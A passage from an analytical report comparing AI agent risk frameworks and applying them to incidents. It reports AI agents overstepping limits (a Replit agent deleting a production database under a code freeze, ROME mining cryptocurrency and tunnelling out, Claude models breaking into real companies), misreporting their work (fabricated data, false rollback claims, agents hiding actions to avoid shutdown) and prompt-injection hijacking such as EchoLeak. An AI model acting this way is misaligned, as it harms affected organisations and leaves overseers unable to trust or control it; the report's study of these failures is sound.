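| Safety failure that no adversary triggered | 92 | 87 |
| Weakness that somebody reported responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Demonstration by researchers | 86 | 3 |

Of the 184 records with real harm, 87 (about 47%) were failures without an adversary. This is a good reason not to treat such failures as a minor addition to security work. But the figure doesn't show how often agents fail in practice, because Kumar and colleagues could collect only what people had made public, and some of their records concern a person who acted on an AI system's output rather than an agent that acted by itself.

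Security tests have the same bias. InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents, contains only attacks through planted instructions, so an agent could pass every case and still delete a customer's records after misunderstanding an ordinary request. Kumar and colleagues also found that it covers only three of the twelve kinds of system in their registry.

In their launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario tie most of the ten entries to an incident and insist that the risks are not theoretical. The incidents differ in kind, though. For goal hijacking, they cite EchoLeak, an attack in which a crafted email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak private data. Kumar and colleagues class EchoLeak as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer. The vulnerability was real and Microsoft needed to fix it, but an attack that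 researchers have shown to work is weaker evidence of danger than one that has exposed somebody's data.

The list has other limits. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), from the network equipment company, credits OWASP with turning scattered research into testable categories, but criticises the list as deliberately narrow, short on detail about how attacks appear in practice and hard to translate into specific controls. Any top ten is narrow, but being hard to translate into controls is a more serious fault in a list meant to help people block harm. However, OWASP publishes separate guides on building secure agents and modelling threats to them.

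### Rogue agents

ASI10, rogue agents, is the entry closest to misalignment. Sotiropoulos describes rogue agents as compromised or malicious agents that depart from their intended goals, work together secretly, copy themselves or take over workflows. He compares them to insider threats, the security term for employees and others who abuse access they were given. *Rogue agents*, a lesson from the software security company Snyk, gives almost the same definition but adds that each of a rogue agent's actions may look reasonable by itself. Ordinary security rules check one action at a time, so they can miss a harmful pattern.

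An example associated with this entry is an agent assigned to cut a company's computing costs. It deletes backups because storing them costs money. The bill goes down, and nobody notices the problem until the company needs to restore something. This is specification gaming, and it requires no attacker. The agent may not even exceed its permissions, since a rule that lets it delete unused files could allow every deletion.

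Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications*, a summary by another security company, lists this example beside an agent that keeps sending out private data after a single prompt injection. Both agents appear to be working against their owner, but an attacker redirected the one sending out data, while the other was following a target that its owner chose badly.

People who summarise the entry disagree about which of these it mainly covers:

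- Sotiropoulos calls rogue agents "compromised or malicious" on one slide and "misaligned or compromised" on another.
- Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe the entry in the launch post as "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action", with no mention of compromise. Their example is an agent that deleted a database at the software company Replit.
- *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) shortens it to "rogue agent misalignment".
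- Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* refers to agents "drifting or being compromised".

*Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a paper on a popular open-source agent, goes furthest in addressing misalignment. It treats rogue behaviour as an internal alignment failure that can happen without an attacker. But one of the main causes it gives is purely a malfunction, in which software drops an instruction while condensing an agent's memory. "Rogue" can therefore refer to an agent that has been hijacked, is misaligned or has lost an instruction.

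This breadth makes sense if, as PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10* states, the entry covers how an agent behaves once it has begun to diverge, not the intrusion that may have started the divergence. Prompt injection or a tampered component could be the cause. On this reading, ASI10 resembles loss of control because both are states that several causes can produce, whereas most of the other entries describe a way into that state. An incident can start as a goal hijack under ASI01 and continue as a rogue agent under ASI10.

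This works well for the people who have to contain the agent, as they need to stop it before they can investigate, but less well for repairs. If an attacker planted instructions in an agent's memory, the company can wipe the memory, close the way in and restart the agent. If the agent deleted backups because it was rewarded only for saving money, a clean copy will probably delete them again. The company can't tell from the label which repair it needs. Researchers can't use the label to measure how common misalignment is either, because Kumar and colleagues also apply ASI10 to agents that an adversary operates.

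Aikido's safeguards are strict governance, sandboxing (running the agent in an isolated environment), monitoring of the agent's behaviour and a kill switch. Sotiropoulos adds regular tests for rogue behaviour and advises companies to treat unusual behaviour as they would a possible insider threat. A kill switch is useful against an agent that keeps sending out data, but it can't bring back deleted backups. The company that lost its backups would have done better to keep them where the agent had no access. It could also have corrected the badly chosen target by telling the agent to cut costs without reducing the company's ability to recover from a failure.

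### Microsoft: security failures and safety failures

Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, published a classification of failures in AI agents eight months before OWASP's list. *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) presents it as a continuation of work on AI failures that the team began in 2019. The team interviewed practitioners and examined existing agents and designs it expected to see later.

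Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* classifies each failure by whether it affects security or safety, and by whether it is new to agents or already existed in earlier AI systems. A security failure damages the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the system, while a safety failure harms users or society in some other way, for instance by giving some people worse service.

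| | New with agents | Known from earlier AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| **Security** | Somebody impersonates an agent, or adds a malicious agent to a group | Somebody poisons the system's memory or hides instructions in its material |
| **Safety** | An agent puts its objective ahead of a user's safety | The system makes up facts or misinterprets instructions |

Microsoft doesn't list misalignment as a separate category. The closest category is an agent that puts its objective ahead of a user's safety, which Microsoft places among the safety failures that are new with agents. This covers many cases of specification gaming but doesn't obviously cover an agent that hides its actions from its overseers.

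Security and safety failures can also overlap. The distinction depends on the kind of damage, and an agent can cause security damage without an attacker. The agent that deleted the backups pursued its objective too far, which sounds like a safety failure, but it also made the company's data unavailable, which is a security failure. NIST's January 2026 request for information avoided this problem by counting misaligned objectives as one of its three classes of security risk.

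Still, the division is useful inside a large company, where one team often handles intrusions and another handles harm to users. Separating new failures from familiar ones is also useful, because a team can adapt its existing defences to the familiar ones and save its research for the new ones. However, these classifications go out of date. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) describes the first version as largely forward-looking, and Microsoft revised it in June 2026 after a year of testing.

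### The cyber agencies of five countries

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced joint guidance with the NSA and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is the Australian edition. The guidance is non-binding advice for governments, critical infrastructure operators and businesses.

The agencies divide the risks into five groups:

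- **Privilege:** an agent has more access than it needs, or somebody steals its identity.
- **Design and configuration:** the people who set up the system make insecure choices, such as checking an agent's permissions only when it starts.
- **Behaviour:** the agent acts unexpectedly or harmfully, or somebody exploits it.
- **Structure:** the connections between agents, tools and outside components let failures spread.
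- **Accountability:** people can't work out what an agent did or why.

They place misalignment under behaviour and discuss it more fully than OWASP's summaries or Microsoft's taxonomy do. Their example of specification gaming is an agent that has to keep a system running for as long as possible and disables security updates because they require a restart. They also describe agents that behave differently during tests, misreport their actions to avoid being shut down, or conceal weaknesses they have found.

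Besides misalignment, the behaviour group includes agents that misread ambiguous requests and agents that attackers manipulate through prompt injection. The scenario that introduces the group is a case of misuse. An insider asks an agent to install a security patch and to "clean up the firewall logs" while it is there. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow this, even though the insider isn't among the staff who should be able to give such an order. The scenario could equally be classified under privilege.

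The phrase "rogue agents" appears in the group on structure, where it means compromised agents that spread false information or malicious plans to others. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list only attacks as causes, such as stolen passwords and poisoned components. The OWASP launch post uses the phrase in nearly the opposite sense, emphasising agents that act on their own initiative.

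These inconsistencies matter less than they would in a law, because no deadline or fine depends on which group a risk is in, and the agencies organise their recommendations by stage of work, from design to daily operation. Many of the recommendations reduce several risks at once. The agencies advise organisations to give each agent its own identity and the least access its task requires. They also recommend increasing an agent's independence gradually, requiring human approval for high-stakes actions and being able to return the system to an earlier version. Agents should run in an environment where they can't write to the logs, so that they can't falsify their own records.

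A few recommendations are specifically about misalignment. The agencies tell developers to use adversarial tests to look for specification gaming, and to reward agents for respecting security limits as well as for completing the task. A developer that followed this advice would be less likely to build an agent like the one that turned off its updates.

The agencies' strictest recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This limits the damage from every cause, but many organisations already use agents for riskier or more sensitive work. The agencies write that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. Organisations in those sectors can't rely on the task being low-risk, so they depend much more on the other controls.

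### Singapore's framework and the limits of its Consensus

Singapore's government published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It sorts risks by their results: erroneous actions, unauthorised actions, biased or unfair actions, data breaches and disruption to connected systems. It advises organisations to limit an agent's powers before using it, make particular people accountable, apply technical controls and help users act responsibly. It doesn't list misalignment as a risk. If an agent gamed its score, that would count as an erroneous or unauthorised action, in the same categories as simple mistakes and the actions of hijacked agents.

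A separate document from Singapore is more explicit about what such controls can achieve. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, led the writing of a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It followed a conference in Singapore in May. A companion report on managing the risks of agents covers ten principles:

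- **Design and development:** least privilege, traceable identity and auditability
- **Testing and deployment:** validated deployment, resilience to attack and stability among groups of agents
- **Operation:** assurance while the agent runs, the ability to interrupt it, legibility (people can understand what it is doing) and human oversight

Most of these would be familiar to a reader of the cyber agencies' guidance. But the contributors also say, as most security guidance doesn't, that the controls they map don't cover agents that effectively pursue misaligned goals. The controls are for agents that malfunction or that somebody has compromised or misused.

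The word "effectively" limits the exclusion to agents competent enough to keep pursuing their goal when a control gets in the way. An agent that clumsily games its score is much like one that makes mistakes, and an approval step will often catch both.

Misalignment instead belongs mainly to the research agenda. Casper and Mindermann report that AI systems' ability to undermine control has become a major challenge for safety testing in practice. Research priorities include tests that still work when a model recognises them and ways to verify oversight when developers have handed much of it to other AI systems. These are open research problems, so a company can't just add them to its controls.

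### How far controls on the path can go

The best argument for sorting by path is that it lets a company act without first working out why an agent might do harm. Backups in an account that the cost-cutting agent couldn't reach would have survived its attempt to save money, and they would also have survived a hijacking or an employee's malicious order.

Logs reduce harm less directly, by helping people notice a problem sooner and then tell one cause from another. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents can produce enormous, repetitive logs, so a company needs a way to find the useful parts.

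Approvals are less dependable than they look because the approver often relies on the agent's own description of the action. In Sotiropoulos's example for ASI09, a finance employee approves a fraudulent payment after an assistant reports that it has checked the company's policy requirements. An attacker had corrupted the assistant's memory, but a misaligned agent could give the same false assurance. Showing the employee the payment details and the result of an independent check would be safer. People also tire of approving requests, so a company should probably require approval only for actions that are costly or hard to reverse.

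All of these controls work best against an agent that doesn't try to get around them. An agent that has misread a request will usually stop when the system refuses it permission. A hijacked agent may try again, but often only in ways its attacker suggested. A capable agent with a misaligned goal has a reason to look for another route, such as a different tool, a forgotten password or a persuasive message to the person who can approve the action. The agents that got past OpenAI's network restrictions in 2026 showed that this can happen in practice.

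The controls still offer some protection against misalignment, because an agent can't delete a backup it has no means of reaching, whatever its goal. But the company has to be right about what the agent can reach, and its judgement becomes less reliable as agents get better at finding weaknesses. Casper and Mindermann also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, so companies have plenty to gain from applying ordinary controls properly. Those controls seem adequate for most agents in offices today, but they give much less reason for confidence in the most capable agents.

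A company's controls also cover only its own systems. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. In the simplest, one organisation governs every agent and can change any of them. In a shared marketplace, several organisations follow agreed rules, but none controls the others' agents. On the open internet, no central authority governs the agents. Some failures arise only when agents interact, so no single organisation can prevent them. The company with the mailbox agent can cut its own agent's permissions, but not those of a supplier's agent that sends it misleading messages.

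Reid and colleagues therefore identify both the control for each risk and who can act on it, which is a useful supplement to tracing the path to harm. For example, blocking false messages between agents might require a common way to verify identities, which one company can't establish alone. Remedies depend more on shared rules and public infrastructure in less controlled settings.

### How thinly other frameworks cover agents

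Security specialists have written a great deal about agents in a short time, but most broader frameworks have not caught up. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) compares its classification with 18 external frameworks. The taxonomy, from the AI auditor Eticas, has 70 active subcategories in 10 categories, one of which is agentic AI. Including that category exposed what the paper calls a structural governance gap, because the major regulations were written before agents were in common use.

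An older law can still apply to agents, as the AI Act does, so the gap is more in detail than in coverage. A general duty to make a system accurate or secure doesn't specify how an auditor should test whether an agent will accept a false message from another agent, or delete backups to meet a target.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues note that there are at least 74 AI risk taxonomies and that almost all of them only list risks. They propose separating each risk from the mechanisms by which it appears, then designing a test for each mechanism. For example, a model can leak personal information that a user has just given it, or information that it memorised in training. They grade leaks of memorised information more strictly because the user cannot know that such a leak could happen. A 30% leak rate gets the worst severity rating for memorised information, compared with 60% for information from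 the user.

Tests can also show how much a result depends on pressure. In published results, a 2023 version of GPT-4 never revealed email addresses that a user had given it when simply asked for them, but it did so 51% of the time after seeing one example of such a leak and 84% after three. The model is long out of date, but the same approach would suit agents. An auditor could test whether a cost-cutting agent deletes backups under an easy target, then make the target harder and see whether its behaviour changes.

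## The same incidents under each framework

The histories of the empty mailbox were fictional, so their causes were given. Investigators of a real incident start from the damage and have to work out the cause, often from incomplete records. Four incidents from 2025 and 2026 show how much harder this makes it to sort them.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from the company Replit. He had declared a code freeze, a ban on all changes. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of AI harm, the agent deleted a production database (one that a live service depends on), produced fake data and test results, and wrongly said that a rollback to an earlier version was impossible. Lemkin wrote in a post reproduced by LatestLY that the rollback had worked. NDTV reported that Replit's chief executive,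 Amjad Masad, promised a refund and an investigation. The company also began separating test databases from production ones and added a planning-only mode for the agent, according to Fortune (2025).

EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant, is a confirmed hijacking with no known victim. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that Aim Security discovered an outsider's email could direct the assistant, which had access to an organisation's internal content. In the researchers' controlled test, the assistant retrieved data from outside the email and sent it where an attacker could read it, without the user having to click on anything. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, fixed it and reported no known attacks on customers. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study, calls it a "real-world" exploit in its subtitle, which is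 accurate about the product but could suggest that somebody lost data.

The third incident happened in training. *Let It Flow* (2025), by a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba, describes how the team built an agent called ROME. Early one morning, a firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team suspected a wrong setting or an intruder, but the violations recurred at times that matched episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The team then found in the model's logs that the agent had started the actions itself. It had diverted computing power to mining and, in one instance, opened a connection to an outside machine that could have weakened the team's control of the network. The team hadn't prompted the agent to do any of this, and its tasks didn't require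 it.

The last incident comes from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In these tests, Claude models had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. According to the prompt, they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular. One fictional company shared its name with a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, then found the real company and broke in. It obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, it eventually concluded in its written reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

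### How the frameworks sort them

| Framework | Replit | EchoLeak | ROME | Claude's break-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Malfunction (reliability) | Malicious use, and also a reliability failure | Malfunction (reliability) | Malfunction (reliability) |
| EU AI Act: a serious incident? | Probably not | No | Probably not | Possibly, depending on the data |
| EU Code of Practice: loss of control? | On a literal reading | Doubtful | On a literal reading | On a literal reading |
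| NIST, NSA and CISA: a control incident? | Yes | No | Yes, unless a person directed it | Probably |
| Google DeepMind's risk areas | Mistake or misalignment | Misuse | Probably misalignment | Mistake at first, then arguably misalignment |
| OWASP's top ten | Rogue agent | Goal hijack | Rogue agent | Tool misuse |

The International AI Safety Report puts three of the incidents in the same category, even though one agent deleted data, another mined cryptocurrency and a third attacked a company. It groups them because people could stop the agents without great difficulty.

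The EU AI Act row uses only the Act's definition of a serious incident, because none of these agents was clearly a high-risk system and the high-risk rules don't apply yet. Lemkin got the data back, so serious harm to property is hard to argue. EchoLeak harmed nobody, and the main harm from ROME was to its developers, who lost computing time. Claude's break-in is less clear, because it might have breached obligations that protect fundamental rights if the database rows it reached held personal data about people in the EU.

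The Code of Practice treats loss of control as a risk to assess in advance, so its row shows whether the incident matches the definition. In three of the cases, people failed to direct a model reliably. In EchoLeak, the assistant's owner also failed to direct it, but the attacker was able to. The drafters probably did not mean to call this loss of control.

The control incident row depends on who gave the instructions. Lemkin's agent qualifies because it broke an explicit instruction. EchoLeak falls outside the definition because an adversary directed the assistant. Claude's case is less clear. Anthropic had told it to attack a fictional company and had set no limits on where to look, but the simulation was meant to be the boundary. NIST, NSA and CISA also list exploiting a "misconfiguration introduced by human error" as an example of what a control incident could involve, which describes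 this case well.

Google DeepMind's scheme splits Claude's break-in into two stages. At first, the cause of the harm was outside the model, because the prompt contained false information about the internet. Once Claude had concluded in its reasoning that the target was real, the false information no longer explained why it continued. For ROME, the cause seems to be its training, which would make the case misalignment in DeepMind's broad sense even if the agent had no plan.

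OWASP's launch post labels EchoLeak and the Replit incident. ROME best fits OWASP's rogue agent entry, while the Claude incident better fits tool misuse because Claude kept working on its assigned task. Broader guidance makes fewer distinctions between these cases. Singapore's framework, for example, could describe the Replit, ROME and Claude incidents as unauthorised actions.

EchoLeak is the easiest of the four incidents to explain, because researchers wrote the attack and know what instructions it contained. Even so, it falls under two of the International AI Safety Report's categories. Some labels for the other three incidents depend on facts about the agent that nobody has established.

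### Why one incident can be both in and out of control

The frameworks disagree most about loss of control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI risk research group Apollo Research, found that definitions differ in how capable the AI must be, whether people lose oversight or control, and whether they can get it back. Other industries use the term no more consistently. In car safety it can mean a skid, and in cybersecurity it can mean someone seeing personal data without permission.

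The definitions they collected include one from the research organisation RAND and one from a US Senate bill introduced by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in 2025. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a later paper from the Institute for Security and Technology (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), adds its own definition, as does *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The Replit case shows how much all these definitions differ.

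| Definition | What loss of control requires | Does Replit fit? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | People can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Yes, read literally |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Any of several events, such as a system acting against its instructions | Yes, unless the closing words about harm to humanity apply to the whole list |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | AI operates outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it | No |
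| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | The same, but regaining control is extremely costly or impossible | No |
| RAND | Oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI, with potentially catastrophic results | No |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | The operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse unwanted outcomes | No, since the rollback worked |
| Huang and colleagues | AI stays beyond effective human control and causes irreversible consequences | No |

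Stix and colleagues accept that a literal reading of the Code's definition of loss of control covers the Replit incident. Lemkin told the agent to change nothing and it deleted a database, so he couldn't reliably direct it. The same reading would cover the case in which OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase after a user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Neither case counts as loss of control under the Safety Report's definition, because regaining control was simple.

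But they argue that the literal reading of the Code is wrong. The Code lists loss of control as a systemic risk, and such risks must be able to have a significant impact on the EU market and spread at scale, neither of which is true of one deleted database. They also think such a broad definition would raise false alarms and make people sceptical of the serious cases. The argument from the Code's structure seems right for this incident but weaker for the underlying tendency, because if thousands of companies use the same model, a tendency to ignore instructions could spread even though each failure is small.

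### Three degrees, and where the lines come from

Stix and colleagues propose replacing the single term "loss of control" with a scale. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. "Bounded loss of control" causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict loss of control" is permanent and affects humanity as a whole, as extinction would. Only the last two count as loss of control. They class the Replit incident as a deviation, and ROME and Claude's break-in would almost certainly be deviations too.

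To find out where the lines should go, they reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies. They looked for passages that explained in detail how an AI system could cause an outcome, and kept those that fitted at least one of four definitions, including the Code's and the Safety Report's. This left 40 scenarios. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage, using existing research on similar disasters or their own rough calculations.

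They then plotted the 12 by severity (how many people the event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Eight were bounded, including two pandemics, a war and two critical infrastructure failures, and the other four ended in human extinction.

The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is $1.4 billion in damage. Stix and colleagues set it by adjusting for inflation a $1 billion threshold from a 2011 US government assessment of national threats, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least that much. Their scale is logarithmic, with $550 trillion at 100 points, so every tenfold increase in cost adds about 7 points and $1.4 billion scores 62.

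The cheapest scenario plotted in the Playbook would cost about $30 billion, more than 20 times the $1.4 billion threshold. Any threshold between the cost of the Replit incident and $30 billion would have sorted the cases the same way, so the 12 scenarios don't support $1.4 billion in particular. The 2011 US assessment also used a much lower threshold, $100 million, for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. If an agent did $500 million of damage to a power grid, the US assessment would treat it as a national-level event, but the Playbook would classify it as a deviation.

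Stix and colleagues acknowledge that their boundaries aren't exact and that economic damage is an imperfect measure. They also acknowledge that they used one cost estimate for both severity and persistence, so the graph can't show a case that is severe but brief, or minor but impossible to stop. They left out the gradual disempowerment of people because its results are too uncertain to price.

Most of the reviewed works also never use the term "loss of control". People who write about the future of AI tend to describe disasters, so a collection of their scenarios will contain few that cause little damage. The collection is therefore fair evidence of what worries researchers, but weaker evidence of what the term ought to mean.

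### Misalignment and pure malfunction

The Playbook also divides malfunctions into misalignment and pure malfunction. Its example of a pure malfunction is a failure in two early OpenAI models, GPT-2 and GPT-3. When a user asked what a rare string of characters referred to, the model explained the word "distribute". The string had hardly appeared in training, so the model had never learned to use it.

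Stix and colleagues argue that either kind of malfunction could cause a loss of control if a very capable system already had enough access and permissions. Solving alignment would not be enough, because nobody can prove in advance that a complex system will never fail in an unknown way. They conclude that most paths from this "state of vulnerability" eventually lead to loss of control.

This conclusion depends on how the risk changes over time. If each deployment carried an independent 1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in a hundred deployments would be about 63%. If the chance started at 1% and halved with each deployment, the chance of at least one disaster would stay below 2% however many deployments there were. A pure malfunction also gives an agent no reason to resist correction, so the agent should usually be easier to contain. The advice to limit what agents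 can access makes sense for either cause.

They also treat malfunction as necessary for loss of control, and mention misuse only as a possible cause of malfunction. Like the International AI Safety Report's categories, this approach leaves no obvious place for a system that someone designed to escape human control.

### What the records show about motive

In the ROME incident, the team matched firewall alerts to training logs to establish which episodes had produced the traffic and that the agent had issued the commands. The records didn't show what the mining was for. *Let It Flow* calls the behaviours "instrumental side effects" of training, which suggests that they served some other goal. But the team found that the tasks didn't require them, so the link to a goal is an inference.

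Others have interpreted the same account differently. A LessWrong commenter, sfv, thinks the agent treated its restricted environment as an obstacle and was trying to get more resources for its task, and that it did not intend to escape. Axios' headline, *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), implies that the agent wanted freedom and tried to hide. The agent may also have had no plan and simply repeated sequences of commands that resembled its training material. Even if a log shows an agent starting an action, a person may have directed it through an instruction hidden in something the agent had read.

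In the Replit case, the evidence includes the agent's own messages, some of which were false. When the rollback worked, Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options, according to Fortune. The first would suggest deception and the second an error. The agent also said it had panicked, but language models learn from human writing, in which people often explain mistakes this way, so investigators can learn little from this explanation about what caused the deletion.

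Summaries of the incident can make the agent's motive sound more certain than it is. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in an international incident monitor, states that the agent fabricated data "to cover up the error". The AI Incident Database reports the fabricated data and the incorrect claim about the rollback without giving a purpose, which is safer. To go further, an investigator could check whether the agent had looked up the recovery options before it ruled them out.

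Anthropic had more evidence because Claude writes out its reasoning. In another of the July incidents, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. Early in its reasoning, the model noted that this would be a real attack, and "NOT okay", if the internet were real. It then concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was in 2026. It may have made an honest mistake because it expected an earlier year, or it may have been rationalising so that it could finish the task. The written reasoning is consistent with both explanations, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always show what produced its behaviour.

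Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The misconfigured tests support this view. But a model can also be misaligned by pursuing an assigned goal further than anybody wanted. Opus 4.7 arguably did this when it kept attacking a company it had identified as real. In the third incident, a newer research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into a company's application, then stopped after realizing the target was real. The difference suggests that the models' tendencies mattered as well as the faulty set-up, although Anthropic warns that this was not a controlled comparison. Anthropic also has an interest in how people classify its incidents, so the outside review it was discussing with METR would be useful.

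Repeated tests can provide more evidence about motive than a single incident. Huang and colleagues used 29 tasks to score 13 models on misaligned motive, capability to cause harm and ability to evade monitoring. They multiplied the three scores, so a very low score on any one produces a low combined score. Across the models, the combined scores had a correlation of 0.84 (1 would be a perfect match) with how often each model completed a harmful objective undetected in 400 simulated cases. The correlation fell to 0.57 when they compared individual scenarios.

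Part of this agreement is built in, because each scenario was designed around the same traits that the tasks measure. "Motive" here also means a pattern of behaviour, such as protecting itself or seeking power, which is a reasonable way to use the word for a machine. An investigator has good grounds for saying what drives an agent to delete backups if it does so in 40 out of 50 tests when storage costs count against it and never otherwise, but not if the only evidence is the log of one deletion.

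### Motive, severity or broken instructions

Classifying incidents by motive is most useful for deciding what to fix. If Claude broke into a company only because its prompt was false, better test environments should prevent a repeat. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* sets out such a fix, with no internet access by default and a check before every evaluation. If the model also tends to carry on when it shouldn't, it needs further training. Anthropic plans some further training too, because it judged that Mythos 5's behaviour fell short whatever the model believed. However, investigators often learn the motive last, if at all.

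Severity is easier to establish and helps a government decide how urgently to respond. But it barely distinguishes the incidents here, because none came near $1.4 billion. It also depends heavily on luck. Replit's agent did limited damage because a backup existed, and the same act without one could have ruined a business.

Some severity scales consider more than damage. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose warning levels from 0 to 5 for the overall state of AI, based on where worrying behaviour appears, how often, and whether it involves concealment or measurable harm. Signs seen only in research belong at level 1, and isolated incidents in real use at level 2. ROME alone would point to level 1, even though its attempt to obtain resources is one of their seven indicators of loss of control, while Replit would point to at least level 2. The scale suits a warning system because the level can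 rise before serious damage occurs.

Classifying by broken instructions catches small incidents early and requires less guesswork about the agent. It works less well when no instruction covered what the agent did. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which an Anthropic model had to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. Probably nobody had thought to forbid this, but any sensible employee would have known not to do it.

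It is probably best to begin with the instruction the agent broke, since people can check it against prompts, permissions and logs. They can then use severity to decide how quickly to act and whom to tell. Any motive given should stay provisional until somebody has tested the model, and it is better to leave motive blank in a report than to guess.

### What incident collections can count

Collections of incidents and risks record intent in different ways. The registry by Kumar and colleagues records whether an adversary was involved, which separates EchoLeak from the other three cases without any claim about an agent's goals. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks that researchers gathered from published documents, has a causal taxonomy that codes whether a person or an AI system causes a risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment.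 The taxonomy defines an intentional outcome as the expected result of pursuing a goal, so coders can apply the term to AI systems as well as people.

EchoLeak would be easy to code this way as human, intentional and after deployment. ROME would be coded as AI and before deployment, but its intent depends on whether the agent expected the mining to achieve something. For Replit, the best choice may be the option for unclear cases. The repository's totals count how often documents describe a kind of risk, which may differ greatly from how often it arises with agents.

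Automated labelling also introduces errors. OECD's *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026) summarises the case well, but the reason the monitor gives for its label refers to a wrongful-death lawsuit about a chatbot, apparently from a different story. The entry on Replit gives "permanent data loss" as a reason, although Lemkin recovered the data.

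Coding every incident correctly still wouldn't reveal the true mix of causes, because most collections contain only what somebody noticed and made public. Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six that had led to three incidents. It had managed to reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had detected the activity. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found a fourth incident, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. That incident had happened in January, and nobody found it until August.

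Some incidents, such as data theft, are also easier to miss than others, such as the deletion of a database. Researchers demonstrated ShadowLeak, an attack similar to EchoLeak, on ChatGPT. The data left from OpenAI's servers, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the customer's own browser and security records might therefore show nothing. Hijackings could be undercounted for this reason, but security researchers have a strong incentive to publish their demonstrations, which raises the count.

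The reports come disproportionately from a few large developers. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) recounts that after OpenAI's disclosure in the summer of 2026, other developers quickly found similar incidents that they had not previously discovered or disclosed. A rise in reports about one company may therefore only mean that the company has started looking for incidents. Matias and Zhang argue for independent reporting that also covers openly available models and the agents people build with them, which no laboratory monitors.

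Even the unit of counting is unsettled, since the visa applications could be one incident or 20. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts such cases into four kinds of behaviour, including submitting sensitive forms and working around restrictions on data, and judges that all had minimal real-world impact. In one case, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), a model told a police department that it might have information about a homicide. Incidents like these can easily outnumber break-ins in a simple count, though they matter much less.

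A developer could get a better estimate by randomly sampling its agents' runs, having people classify each failure by the same rules, and publishing how many runs they checked. That would give a failure rate for that developer's agents in one kind of work. Serious failures are rare enough that even a large sample might contain none, so the developer would still need targeted searches.

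## Liability and consumer protection law: which agent harms they reach

None of the frameworks so far compensates anyone. If an agent injures people or costs them money, they have to rely on liability law, under which courts decide after a harm occurs who should pay. Consumer protection law overlaps with liability law and also lets public authorities act against businesses that mislead or mistreat their customers. People often think of both as law for accidents, since most claims concern careless companies or unsafe products and few depend on intent.

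A court can order compensation for an agent's misaligned act much as it can for the agent's mistakes, and sometimes also when someone hijacks the agent. The bigger gaps in liability law concern the type and size of the loss. A business whose database an agent deletes may have no claim under the EU's product liability law, and no company could pay for a catastrophe that cost trillions of dollars.

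To win compensation, a claimant generally needs all of the following:

- damage of a kind that the law recognises
- a defect in a product, or fault (usually carelessness) by a person or company
- a causal link between the defect or fault and the damage
- a defendant whom a court can hold responsible
- enough money or insurance on the defendant's side to pay

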